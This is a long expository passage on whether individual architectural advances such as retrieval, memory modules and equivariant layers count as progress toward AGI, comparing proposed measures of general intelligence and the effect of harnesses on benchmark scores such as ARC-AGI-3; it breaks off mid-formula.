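# Whether specific architectural advances count as progress toward artificial general intelligence

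## The question and the terms it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI able to do, or learn to do, the range of cognitive tasks that humans can. Researchers dispute the exact definition. Few of them try to build such a system all at once. Most improve one part of an AI system, for example with a new kind of neural network layer, an attached memory, or a better training method. The inventors of a part often present it as a step toward AGI, and critics often reply that it is only a useful tool. Who is right depends a good deal on what "a step toward" means.

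Retrieval augmentation fetches text or records from an external store and gives them to a model while it produces its answer. In *Information Retrieval for Artificial General Intelligence*, Zhai (2025) argued that information retrieval "is essential to achieving AGI", partly because nobody can update a model every minute and a search engine seems the only way for it to get today's share price. Three months later, in *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) called reliance on retrieval augmentation a "capability contortion", their term for using a strength in one ability to cover a weakness in another. They argued that search hides a model's unreliable recall and its lack of any lasting memory for experience.

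These positions contradict each other less than they seem to. Zhai mostly describes what a finished AGI would need, while Hendrycks and colleagues describe what can be concluded from the abilities of present systems. An AGI might well use a search engine, as people do, even though attaching one to a current model brings that model no closer to AGI. Distinguishing these claims requires some definitions.

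### Models, training and tests

A model is a large mathematical function. A language model takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for each possible next fragment. Software picks a fragment, appends it to the text, and runs the function again until the answer is complete. The parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the function, and the largest models have many billions of them. Training sets their values. A program repeatedly compares the model's predictions with real text and slightly changes each parameter in the direction that would have reduced the error. Later rounds of training favor answers that people or automatic checks rate as good. Compute is the amount of arithmetic needed to train a model and to run it afterward. Developers can often get better answers by using more compute to let a model generate more intermediate reasoning before it answers.

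A model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so it answers using those parameters and its context window, which is the text it can process at one time. The window holds the question, the conversation so far and any documents someone has pasted in. Retrieval augmentation usually works by adding relevant passages to the window. A new conversation starts with an empty window unless outside software refills it, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues write of "amnesia" in current systems.

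Most leading language models are transformers, a design that Google researchers published in 2017, or close relatives. Each layer, or stage of computation, updates the representation of every text fragment by mixing in information from other fragments. The layer computes the mixing weights afresh for each input, a step called attention. In standard attention, the number of comparisons between fragments grows with the square of the text's length, which is one reason context windows are limited.

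Some researchers want more structure in the design than a transformer has. One example is equivariance, the property that transforming a network's input transforms its output in a matching way. If a program that outlines the cup in a photograph is equivariant to rotation, turning the photograph by a quarter turn turns the outline by a quarter turn and changes nothing else. An ordinary network has to learn this from pictures of cups at many angles, but an equivariant one has it as an inductive bias, an assumption built into a model that makes it prefer some solutions before it sees any data.

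Researchers test whether an architectural advance helps by using benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. A held-out test set contains tasks that developers kept out of training. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, recommend that such sets also stay private, because a system trained on the solutions can score well without any general ability. For tests that are already public, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest an easy check, which is to reword the questions or write similar ones and see whether the system still scores as well.

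### Architecture, training and harness

A benchmark gain can come from a model's architecture, its training method, or the data and compute used to train it, and announcements often don't separate these. The architecture is the fixed design of the model's computation, including its layers, their connections, and any internal memory. The training method is the procedure that sets the model's parameters, and it usually changes together with the data and the amount of compute. Two models with the same architecture can differ greatly because one had more or better training.

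The harness is the software around the finished model that gives it tools, manages its context and controls what it remembers between steps. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses the term more narrowly, for the loop that calls a coding agent's model, handles its requests to use tools and determines when to stop. It calls the standing instructions, tool descriptions and required output format scaffolding. The wider sense, which includes both, is more useful for judging components because everything in it can change while the model stays the same.

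Changes to a model's harness can greatly raise its benchmark score. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7% with a standard harness, which lets the model carry forward notes that it selects, and 99.9% with a harness that preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* had described the effect in July 2026 for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

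Much of the coverage of Astra overlooked the harness's effect on its score. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the widely shared comparison set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although the lower figure came from the standard harness. TNW had printed the same comparison itself. With both models on the same harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. That is still a very large gain, and it came from changes inside the model, whether in architecture, training or size. The remaining 37 points came with the harness, so anyone who credited the whole increase to a new architecture would have misattributed a large part of it.

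The same idea can also move between the three. Retrieval usually sits in the harness, but Zhai proposes training models to leave weather data and sports statistics to a search engine and use their parameters for what it cannot supply. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI* that developers put inductive biases into models, training processes and scaffolding, sometimes explicitly, through the architecture, and sometimes through data broad enough for a model to learn the bias by itself. For example, training a plain network on many rotated photographs can teach it a good part of what an equivariant layer guarantees. So calling a gain an "architectural advance" attributes it to the architecture, which can be wrong even when the gain is real.

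### Four claims in one phrase

"Progress toward AGI" can mean that the component will be part of an AGI when somebody builds one. Call this the membership claim. Zhai largely argues for this claim, listing five retrieval tasks that he thinks an AGI must perform: finding outside information, tracing sources, choosing new material to learn from, matching rules to a situation and recalling similar past cases. But membership is weak evidence of progress, because an AGI will presumably also include ordinary parts such as a power supply. The list also stretches the word "retrieval" to cover both web search and an agent's memory of its own past. A good argument that an AGI needs web search doesn't show that today's search tools are a step toward that kind of memory.

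The phrase can also mean that the component makes a system more general now. This is the claim that researchers can test directly. Genewein and colleagues define progress in AI capability as doing previously unsolvable tasks autonomously, or reaching equivalent outcomes with fewer resources, and only the first half of that definition bears on generality. Burnell and colleagues divide general intelligence into ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and attention. They deliberately assess what a system accomplishes and stay neutral on how it does so. Under their approach, a component counts only for the difference between the system's profile with it and without it.

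The bottleneck claim is that the component removes an obstacle that nothing else removes. This claim is more demanding. A gain in generality does not establish it, because a system can become more general while the obstacle remains. Hendrycks and colleagues, who call long-term memory storage perhaps the most significant bottleneck, published scores in October 2025 that show this. On their scale, 100% represents a well-educated adult across ten abilities. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, released about two and a half years later, scored 57%, but both scored zero on long-term memory storage.

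*What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) turns the point into a general rule. It argues that the constraints on general intelligence belong to different levels of description and do not reduce to one another, so work on one is not in itself progress on the rest. On this view, a claim to have advanced toward AGI by addressing a single constraint needs checking against the full set. The support is philosophical, not experimental, and builds on Jerry Fodor's 1974 argument that sciences such as psychology do not reduce to physics. The paper's list of requirements is long and includes embodiment, cultural transmission and participation in institutions. A reader who doubts that a general intelligence needs a body can drop that requirement and still accept the rule.

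The last claim is about timing, that the component brings forward the date on which AGI arrives. It compares two histories, one with the component and one without, and it can be true of unglamorous work. Genewein and colleagues report that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of about three each year, and they attribute this largely to accumulated incremental changes rather than a few breakthroughs like the transformer. Few people would call most of those changes a piece of general intelligence, yet together they may have moved the date more than any single famous idea. Moving the date is different from changing people's estimates of it, though the two are easy to confuse. Hendrycks and colleagues' warning that contortions lead to inaccurate assessments of when AGI will arrive is about the estimates.

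### One component, several verdicts

Suppose a laboratory adds a "tally layer" to a transformer. This hypothetical layer only counts things exactly, such as letters in a word, rows in a table, or days between two dates. Held-out scores rise a little in arithmetic, reading and planning, because miscounting had caused some wrong answers in all three. The generality claim is true, while the other three claims depend on what happens next.

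A few years later, models ten times larger might count perfectly well without the layer, and engineers might delete it to save compute. Then no AGI would contain it, and it would never have been the only way past the obstacle. Or every later model might keep the layer because it uses almost no compute, and the first AGI might have one. The membership claim would then be true, but the bottleneck claim would still be false if a one-line program called by the harness would have counted just as well.

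Now suppose that exact counting really does defeat every other method and that an AGI must be able to count. The bottleneck claim is true, and here it brings the membership claim with it: if AGI requires a thing and only one component supplies it, that component (or a descendant of it) will be in the AGI. The timing claim doesn't come along so easily. Say AGI also needs lasting memory and long-range planning, and that without the tally layer researchers would have solved counting in 2030, planning in 2032 and memory in 2035. The date of AGI is the latest of the three,

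$$T = \max(t_{\text{count}},\, t_{\text{plan}},\, t_{\text{memory}}) = 2035,$$

and solving counting today leaves it at 2035. A component that removes a real obstacle brings the date forward only if that obstacle would have been the last to fall.

The reverse can also happen. If the tally layer failed at counting but happened to halve the cost of training, it would remove no obstacle. Experiments on memory would still get cheaper, though, and AGI might arrive in 2034 instead of 2035.

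The formula assumes that the obstacles are overcome independently, which is probably too simple. Better planning might yield better AI research assistants, which then speed up the work on memory. This is compatible with the thesis of *What General Intelligence Requires*, which is about what counts as progress on a constraint, not what might hasten the research. How strong such spillovers are is an empirical question, and it should be a large part of any argument about timing.

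### The order of judgement

Each of the four claims needs a different kind of evidence, and the evidence builds up in a natural order. The first step is to choose a measure of general intelligence, because without one "more general" has no fixed meaning. The second is to decide what counts as part of the system. Burnell and colleagues would evaluate the whole system, including its built-in tools. They concede the awkward result that a model's measured intelligence then depends on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator.

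Once the measure and the boundary are fixed, experiments can test what caused a gain. A new model usually combines new data, more compute and a changed design, and the standard way to separate their effects is an ablation, which removes or replaces one part to see how much of the result depended on it. Genewein and colleagues warn that strong inductive biases make learning more efficient at first but can limit a system as it scales up, in a way that extra compute cannot overcome. A gain may also shrink as models grow, as it did for the tally layer in its first history, in which case it supports the generality claim for very little beyond today's models.

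Retrieval augmentation and equivariant networks are a good pair for testing the whole procedure. Retrieval usually works from outside the model and assumes very little about the problem, so the hard part is the boundary, which means deciding whose ability it is when the answer came from the store. With equivariance the hard part is scale, because the architecture builds in an assumption that can be exactly right for molecules and useless for contracts.

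## Choosing a measure of general intelligence

Researchers have proposed several measures of general intelligence, and these give different answers about which of three hypothetical advances makes a system more general. The first is a memory module that lets a language model recall conversations from last week. The second is a layer with rotational symmetry that lets a network learn to recognize machine parts from a tenth of the usual number of photographs. The third is a more efficient form of attention that lets a model give the same answers twice as fast.

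### Reward across all environments

The most abstract proposal comes from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. Legg and Hutter (2005), in *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents*, described intelligence as an agent's "general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An environment can be anything that responds to the agent's actions and pays it a reward, such as a maze, a card game or a simulated market. They explored the idea at length in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). An agent $\pi$ has the score

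$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}.$$

Here $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the agent's expected total reward in environment $\mu$, on a scale from 0 to 1. $E$ is the set of environments that a computer program could simulate, and the sum runs over all of them. $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. The weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$ halves with every extra bit. An environment whose shortest program has 10 bits gets a weight of 1/1,024, and one that needs 20 bits gets about a millionth.

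Legg and Hutter justified these weights by Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their attempt to tie intelligence to performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. One reason to be wary of that appeal is that Occam's razor is a rule about what to believe, and it does not follow that success in a simple world should count for more than success in a complicated one. The weights also depend on the programming language. Switching to a language that shortens one environment's program by 20 bits increases that environment's weight about a millionfold.

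Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can find the shortest program for every environment. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) call the measure "only asymptotically computable", meaning that a calculation can approach the true value but can never be known to have reached it. They concede that this makes a practical test hard to build.

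The formula still distinguishes between the three laboratories' advances. It has no term for the time an agent takes to think, so faster attention does not raise the agent's score. The memory module raises it considerably, since many environments reward an agent for remembering what happened long ago. The symmetric layer raises the score wherever it shortens learning, because mistakes during learning reduce reward, and the formula subtracts nothing for the assumption the layer's designers built in.

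Under a measure that doesn't penalize built-in knowledge, an agent could score highly while learning very little. The weights add up to a finite total, so a finite list of the simplest environments carries almost all of it. An agent with a ready-made strategy for each environment on the list could do very well if it could tell which one it was in.

### Skill relative to what went into it

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), by the AI researcher François Chollet, argues that a measure of intelligence must control for priors, the knowledge and assumptions a system starts with, and for experience, which includes its training data. With no limit on either, developers can produce systems that are highly skilled at any number of tasks but have almost no ability to generalize. Chollet designed his measure to give such systems little credit. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system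 acquires new skills over a stated range of tasks, given its priors, its experience and how hard it is to generalize from them to those tasks.

*On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) restates the definition as a ratio:

$$\text{intelligence} = \frac{\text{speed of skill acquisition}}{\text{experience, knowledge and structural priors}}$$

This is a sketch. Chollet's own version measures the quantities with algorithmic information theory, the branch of mathematics to which Kolmogorov complexity belongs.

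The symmetric layer shows how the denominator affects measured efficiency. Suppose an ordinary network needs 10,000 photographs to reach a certain accuracy and the symmetric one needs 1,000. If only photographs counted, the symmetric network would be ten times as efficient. But its built-in rule about rotation is a structural prior, so it counts too. If evaluators count the rule as 9,000 photographs, the two networks tie, but if they count it as 4,000, the symmetric network is twice as efficient. The assessment of the layer therefore depends on how evaluators convert the rule into photographs, and there is no obvious way to do that.

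Chollet proposes comparing AI systems with people, using tests built on knowledge that people also start with. The ARC-AGI puzzles follow this approach. They don't solve the problem of measuring how much prior knowledge and experience a system has, but they reduce the advantage it can get from knowledge that humans lack.

On this measure, the memory module counts if it lets a system learn its next skill from fewer examples. A large store of documents does not count in the same way, because its contents belong in the denominator. Faster attention again does not count, because the speed in the numerator is the speed of learning. One speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a discussion in the form of questions and answers, doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to this kind of efficiency, though he accepts that it is one manifestation of intelligence. The doubt seems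 fair. A model that has read much of the internet and can answer questions about medicine, law and chemistry gets little credit for that knowledge on this measure, yet many people would call it fairly general.

### Percentiles and thresholds

Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI framework, first presented in 2023, places each system in a grid without considering how it acquired its skills. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes the definitions of the grid's two axes. Performance is the depth of a system's abilities, judged against human-level performance on a given task. Generality is the range of tasks on which the system reaches a target level of performance. Autonomy has a separate scale and doesn't affect a system's place in the grid.

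The levels run from 0, for no AI, through Emerging to Superhuman. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) gives the thresholds for general systems. A Competent system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, an Expert system at the 90th and a Virtuoso system at the 99th. A Superhuman system outperforms everyone. The framework classed the systems of about 2024 as Emerging AGI. It classed AlphaGo, the program that beat champions at the board game Go, as a Virtuoso narrow system.

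Because a system only has to reach the threshold on "most" tasks, the effect of a single component on its level depends on where the system starts. Suppose there are 100 tasks, and a system reaches the median of skilled adults on 48 of them. A memory module that lifts five more tasks to the median would bring the total to 53 and move the system from Emerging AGI to Competent AGI. The same module would not change the level of a system that starts at 30 tasks. A system with a gap as serious as having no lasting memory could still qualify as Competent if most tasks didn't require lasting memory.

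*Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds a column between narrow and general systems for "broad" ones, which handle diverse tasks in several domains. This would register some advances that the original grid misses, though the steps remain large. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of AGI definitions, rates the framework highly for making generality an explicit axis. It also finds that the link between percentiles and levels needs to be specified further, and that there is no fixed procedure for changing the levels or the choice of benchmarks. Google DeepMind, which builds some of the systems being assessed, remains closely involved in those decisions.

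### Adding up ten abilities

The ten-ability score of Hendrycks and colleagues is detailed enough to show the effect of a single component. They took the abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition. Psychologists derived the model from more than a century of test results, mainly using factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. Each ability contributes up to 10 points. The table shows the scores they gave GPT-4 and GPT-5 in 2025 for each ability.

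| Ability (maximum 10) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | +1 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | +4 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | +6 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | +7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | +2 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | +4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | +6 |
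| Speed | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** | **+30** |

Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models on their official page in August 2026. The profile therefore describes systems as of 2025 and should not be used to represent current ones.

The framework divides each ability into smaller ones, describes tasks to test them, and often sets a pass mark. In the induction test, for example, a system has to work out the rule behind a pattern, from a picture in one version and from a description in words in the other. The evaluators average its percentile on two private problem sets. For each version, it gets no points below the human median, 1 point from the 50th percentile and 2 points from the 90th. GPT-5 got 2 of the 4 available points. Some of the other tasks have no exact pass mark, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that graders may arrive at different totals.

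In a storage test, an evaluator might give the system a new 3,000-word story, let it go through 48 hours' worth of other experience, and then ask about the plot. The questions come in a new session with external tools off, so that neither the context window nor a search engine can supply the answer. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a system might pass with a module that continually adjusts the model's parameters based on its experiences, such as an adapter, which is a small set of extra parameters added to a finished model. The memory module from the first laboratory could earn up to 10 points if it works this way. Faster attention could earn some points for speed. The symmetric layer earns nothing for needing fewer training photographs, because the score doesn't account for the amount of training.

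GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, and 12 of those points came from handling images and audio, which the version of GPT-4 that Hendrycks and colleagues graded could not do. GPT-5 gained 4 points for vision, 6 for hearing, and 2 for holding images or mixed material in working memory. These gains broaden the model's abilities, and a laboratory can achieve much of that breadth by attaching separate components. A speech recognizer can earn 4 points, as many as deduction, planning and adaptation offer together. Pointer fluency, which evaluators can test by having the system draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds, is worth 1 point, the same as planning.

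Hendrycks and colleagues weight the abilities equally. In people, reasoning tests predict performance on other cognitive tests, but that correlation need not hold for machines, so they prefer not to guess which abilities matter most. They admit that other weights could be reasonable. More seriously, they warn that the total can mislead, because a system that scored 90% overall but had no long-term storage would still have a form of amnesia.

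### When one ability is zero

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, turns that warning into a formula. An average lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. Fourati replaces it with the generalized mean, a family of averages with an adjustable exponent $p$:

$$\mathrm{AGI}_p = \left(\frac{t_1^p + t_2^p + \dots + t_n^p}{n}\right)^{1/p} \quad (p \neq 0), \qquad \mathrm{AGI}_0 = \sqrt[n]{t_1\, t_2 \cdots t_n}.$$

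Here $t_i$ is the score on the $i$th of $n$ abilities, or a very small number $\varepsilon$ if the score is below $\varepsilon$, so that the formula still works when a score is zero. With $p = 1$ the formula gives the ordinary average. With $p = 0$ it gives the geometric mean, which multiplies the $n$ scores and takes the $n$th root. With $p = -1$ it gives the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even more. As $p$ approaches minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score.

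Suppose the memory module raises GPT-5's long-term storage from 0 to 5 out of 10 and changes nothing else. The average goes from 57% to 62%. For the geometric mean, leave out $\varepsilon$ for the moment. Before the module, one factor in the product is zero, so the result is zero. Afterward it is

$$(9 \cdot 10 \cdot 10 \cdot 7 \cdot 4 \cdot 5 \cdot 4 \cdot 4 \cdot 6 \cdot 3)^{1/10} = 36{,}288{,}000^{1/10} \approx 5.7,$$

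or 57%. The harmonic mean goes from 0 to about 53%, and the weakest-ability score goes from 0 to 30%, where speed takes over as the lowest. One module, one profile, and a gain of anywhere from 5 to 57 points.

The module also has to be a memory module. Raising working memory from 4 to 9 would again bring the average to 62%, but the geometric mean would stay at zero. The geometric mean treats every ability on the list as a bottleneck, so anyone who uses it has assumed the bottleneck claim before looking at any evidence.

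Fourati's formula raises any score below $\varepsilon$, including zero, to $\varepsilon$, which he sets at one millionth and describes as a minimal detectable competence, or a noise floor. In his appendix he applies it to scores written as fractions of 1 and gets a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5, although his text describes the result as a collapse to near zero. The 16% is based on a total score of 58%. With the 57% profile in the table above, the same calculation gives 15%, so the module would move the score from 15% to 57%.

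The floor sets the starting point, so GPT-5's 16% depends heavily on it. Fourati chose one millionth for numerical convenience, and nobody has measured a competence that low in anything. With a floor of one thousandth, GPT-5 would score 31%, and with one billionth it would score 8%. The size of the jump also needs some caution, because the geometric mean rewards the first point of storage far more than later ones. Without a floor, raising storage from 0 to 1 takes the mean from 0 to about 49%. Going from 1 to 5, surely the greater achievement, adds less than 9 points.

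To avoid choosing a single exponent, Fourati averages the result over all of them from −1 to 1:

$$\mathrm{AGI}_{\mathrm{AUC}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{-1}^{1}\mathrm{AGI}_p\,dp.$$

On this scale GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%. He supports these figures by noting that they are close to the models' results on hard reasoning tests. GPT-4 had scored about 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, and GPT-5's two best-known settings had scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2. This is weak support because the percentages belong to different scales, and the results would no longer have been close if the puzzles had been slightly easier or harder.

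His better argument comes from psychology and engineering. Limits on working memory or processing speed hold back a person's reasoning and learning, and a complex machine is often only as good as its weakest part, so a plain average seems too generous. But a geometric mean can be too harsh. A deaf adult with full marks on the other nine abilities would have an average of 90% and a geometric mean of 0, or 25% with Fourati's floor. No one would conclude that this person lacks general intelligence. Burnell and colleagues remark in a footnote that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently. The argument for multiplying is much stronger for memory than for hearing, but the formula treats them the same.

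The choice of abilities can affect the score as much as the formula does. When Fourati applies a geometric mean inside the abilities as well, GPT-5's reasoning score falls from 70% to 19% because it has a zero for adaptation. Dividing abilities more finely produces more zeros. Fourati also ran the method on 17 ordinary benchmarks, where Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from late 2025, scored 67%. None of these benchmarks tests whether a system remembers anything from an earlier session, so the memory module would have added nothing to the score, whatever the exponent. Fourati argues that a percentage can't represent progress toward AGI unless the tests cover every essential ability.

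### A profile without a total

Publishing no overall score avoids the dispute over averaging. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend reporting the profile beside the score. Burnell and colleagues report only a profile in a Google DeepMind paper dated March 16, 2026. They list eight basic faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. Two more, problem solving and social cognition, combine the others.

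Their protocol has three stages:

1. Evaluators give the system a broad set of tasks aimed at each faculty. The tasks should be private, vary in difficulty and format, and undergo an independent audit.
2. They give the same tasks, with the same instructions and access to tools, to a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school.
3. For each faculty, they work out what percentage of those people the system outperforms, and state how uncertain the estimate is.

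A system below the human median on even one faculty has a significant weakness and will probably struggle with some real-world tasks. A system above the median on all ten matches at least half of the sample on each faculty. Burnell and colleagues treat the 99th percentile on all ten as a sign that a system can match almost anyone in the sample, though they add that no practical sample covers everything people can do. This is still a plan, since the paper profiles only three invented systems and identifies large gaps in the existing tests for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition.

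A system's rating can depend on whom it is compared with. Burnell and colleagues compare a system with adults who finished secondary school, Hendrycks and colleagues with a well-educated adult, and the Levels of AGI framework with skilled adults. A translation component might make a system better at translating than nearly everyone in a general sample but still worse than the median professional translator.

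Burnell and colleagues are neutral about how a system works, so they would test memory by how well the system keeps track of information over time, without requiring a humanlike division into short-term and long-term stores. A module that adjusts parameters and a file of notes that the system rereads could earn the same credit, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues wrote their rules to distinguish the two. How far that neutrality should extend to outside tools is a separate problem that depends on what counts as part of the system.

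Hendrycks and colleagues count speed as one of the ten abilities, while Burnell and colleagues measure it separately because it partly reflects hardware and networks. The third laboratory's faster attention would therefore not change their profile of faculties.

Percentiles miss progress at both ends of the human range. If the memory module takes a system from remembering nothing to remembering poorly, the system may still trail every person in the sample, and its percentile stays at zero. The geometric mean rewards this same step most. Percentiles also miss even large improvements to a system that already reasons better than everyone in the sample.

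### Dropping the word "intelligence"

All these measures try to capture intelligence, and Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, think that this is the mistake. They find three assumptions in tests of machine intelligence. Generality is the aim of performing well across many tasks. Stability assumes that a fixed set of tasks can stand for all the rest. Realism assumes that a real inner trait, intelligence, explains the performance. They would keep only generality and define it as

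$$E_G(M) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim Q}[f_M(t)],$$

where $f_M(t)$ is the performance of model $M$ on task $t$, from 0 to 1, and $Q$ is the mix of tasks it will face. $E_G$ is the average performance over that mix.

In one illustration, three engineers each design a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. One trains the robot for the whole range of sports. Another assumes that only handball and badminton matter, and the robot fails at polo. The third looks for a general "athletic intelligence" and finds that no single version of it fits the conflicting demands of the three games. An engineer can therefore pursue breadth without assuming that some sports matter more than others or that one general ability underlies them all. The example doesn't show that no such ability exists, because it assumes the third robot's failure.

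Models that do better on the ARC puzzles do not reliably rank higher on LMArena, a site where users compare answers and pick the one they prefer. The trends also differ on tasks such as extracting names from text. This is evidence against using puzzle scores to predict practical usefulness. It is weaker evidence against the idea of intelligence behind the puzzles, since people may prefer an answer for its tone.

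Dropping intelligence doesn't remove the need for weights, because somebody still has to choose $Q$. If $Q$ weights all computable environments in proportion to $2^{-K(\mu)}$, the result is Legg and Hutter's measure again, up to a constant factor. If $Q$ consists of what office workers do in a week, a component that makes a system better at spreadsheets looks like a large step in generality, and the memory module's value depends on how much of that work refers back to earlier days.

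Dhar and colleagues recognize that an average over tasks is not enough, because one system may fail at easy tasks and another only at the hardest while their averages agree. They therefore look at $\psi_M(h)$, the model's average success on tasks of difficulty $h$, and measure how widely that success is spread:

$$\Gamma_M = \frac{1}{S_M}, \qquad S_M = \sqrt{\int_0^\infty \psi_M(h)\,(h - c)^2\, dh}.$$

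Here $c$ is the average difficulty at which the model succeeds, and they call $\Gamma_M$ a direct measure of generality. Taken alone, it can rate a more capable system as less general. Suppose one system solves every task up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder, and another solves every task up to difficulty 10. The second can do everything the first can and much more, yet its $\Gamma$ is about 0.11, while the first system's is about 3.5. The measure makes sense only for comparing systems of similar overall ability, so it cannot show whether a component that raises ability has also made a system more general.

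### What each measure rewards

The ability profile, before its scores are totaled, is the most useful of these measures for judging a single component, because it shows which abilities changed and leaves their weighting open to argument. Chollet's measure adds a check on whether the change came from better learning or from more data. The table shows what each measure would credit.

| Measure | Advances it rewards | Advances it ignores or discounts |
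|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence of Legg and Hutter | Anything that earns more reward, especially in simple environments, including built-in strategies | Faster or cheaper computation |
| Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency | Learning an unfamiliar skill from fewer examples | Skill that comes from more data, a larger store of text or built-in rules |
| Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI | Gains that carry a system past a percentile on most tasks | Gains in one ability, and any gain that stops short of the next level |
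| Ten-ability average of Hendrycks and colleagues | A missing sense or ability, up to 10 points each; faster responses | Learning from less data; skill beyond that of a well-educated adult |
| Generalized mean of Fourati, with $p$ at or below 0 | The first trace of a missing ability | Gains in strong abilities while another stays near zero |
| Cognitive profile of Burnell and colleagues | Overtaking more people on any of ten faculties, by any mechanism | Gains below the weakest or above the strongest person in the sample; speed, which they measure separately |
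| Average over a task mix, from Dhar and colleagues | Gains on tasks that are common in the chosen mix | Gains on rare tasks, and gains in learning that don't yet improve performance |

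## Deciding what belongs to the system being judged

An ability profile describes whatever the evaluators tested, so they have to decide what to include. They can test a model with almost nothing around it, with the memory features its maker built for it, or with any tool an engineer thinks of, such as a search engine or a place to write and run programs. The model's parameters stay the same in each case, but the scores may differ enormously. Suppose the first laboratory's memory module is a separate program that stores conversations and retrieves them when needed. Evaluators who test the whole product will find that it can recall last week's conversations, but they will see no effect from the module if they test only the model.

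Testing a model alone on a long task is hard. The model keeps nothing from one request to the next, so before every step some software must select which parts of the past to place in the context window. It can include everything, only the last few steps, or a summary. A test of a "bare" model on a long task is therefore a test of the model with a plain harness, whose designer decided what to leave out.

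### DeepMind's case for the whole system

Burnell and colleagues favor judging the whole system, including its built-in tools, partly for practical reasons. Companies often keep the inner workings of a new system secret, and its parts may not separate cleanly, so isolating the core model will probably become less feasible. They also expect testing the core model alone to become less informative, because customers don't use it by itself. A deployed system has standing instructions and tools, acts on its surroundings, and may be able to call other AI systems. They add that the human brain also has modules with different functions.

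The comparison with the brain supports counting parts that are always present, but it helps less with tools that someone can attach or remove. Deciding whether to count those depends heavily on what "built-in" means. A memory feature that runs in every conversation is clearly built in and a plug-in that one customer in a thousand installs is not, but many tools fall in between, such as a web search that the user can switch off.

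Burnell and colleagues also concede that tools can prevent a test from measuring what it was meant to measure. If a test uses questions about historical events to measure memory for facts, a system that can search the internet may answer every question, but the test then measures its ability to search. Psychologists usually avoid this problem by restricting tools when they test people. For AI systems, Burnell and colleagues want evaluators to consider test by test whether to allow tools, and at the very least to give the human comparison group the same ones.

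Giving people and the system the same tools makes the comparison fair, but the test still doesn't measure what it was designed to measure. If both can search, a history test compares how well they search rather than how much history they know. The equal-tools rule is useful anyway, because evaluators can apply it without knowing what is inside the machine.

### A game without instructions

The choice of what to count as part of the system caused a public dispute in 2026 over ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark on which GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes the benchmark as a set of 135 small games. The Foundation is a nonprofit co-founded by François Chollet, and the benchmark follows his idea of intelligence as efficient learning. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors and has at most seven controls (five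 keys, an undo key and cell selection). The player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting, and the board changes only when the player makes a move.

Each game has several levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player learned earlier. The designers left out letters, numbers and cultural symbols, and relied on knowledge that nearly everyone has, such as that objects persist and can collide. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the Foundation considered only games that at least two of them finished on their first attempt. Humans "solve 100%" of the games only in this sense. OpenAI later estimated from the official logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

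The score depends on how few actions a player needs. For each level $l$, the Foundation compares the number of actions the AI took, $a_l$, with a human baseline, $h_l$, which is roughly the median among people who finished the level:

$$S_l = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2.$$

An AI that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. The cap of 1.15 stops one lucky shortcut from dominating the result. Later levels count for more. If a game has $n$ levels and the AI finishes the first $k$, its score for the game is

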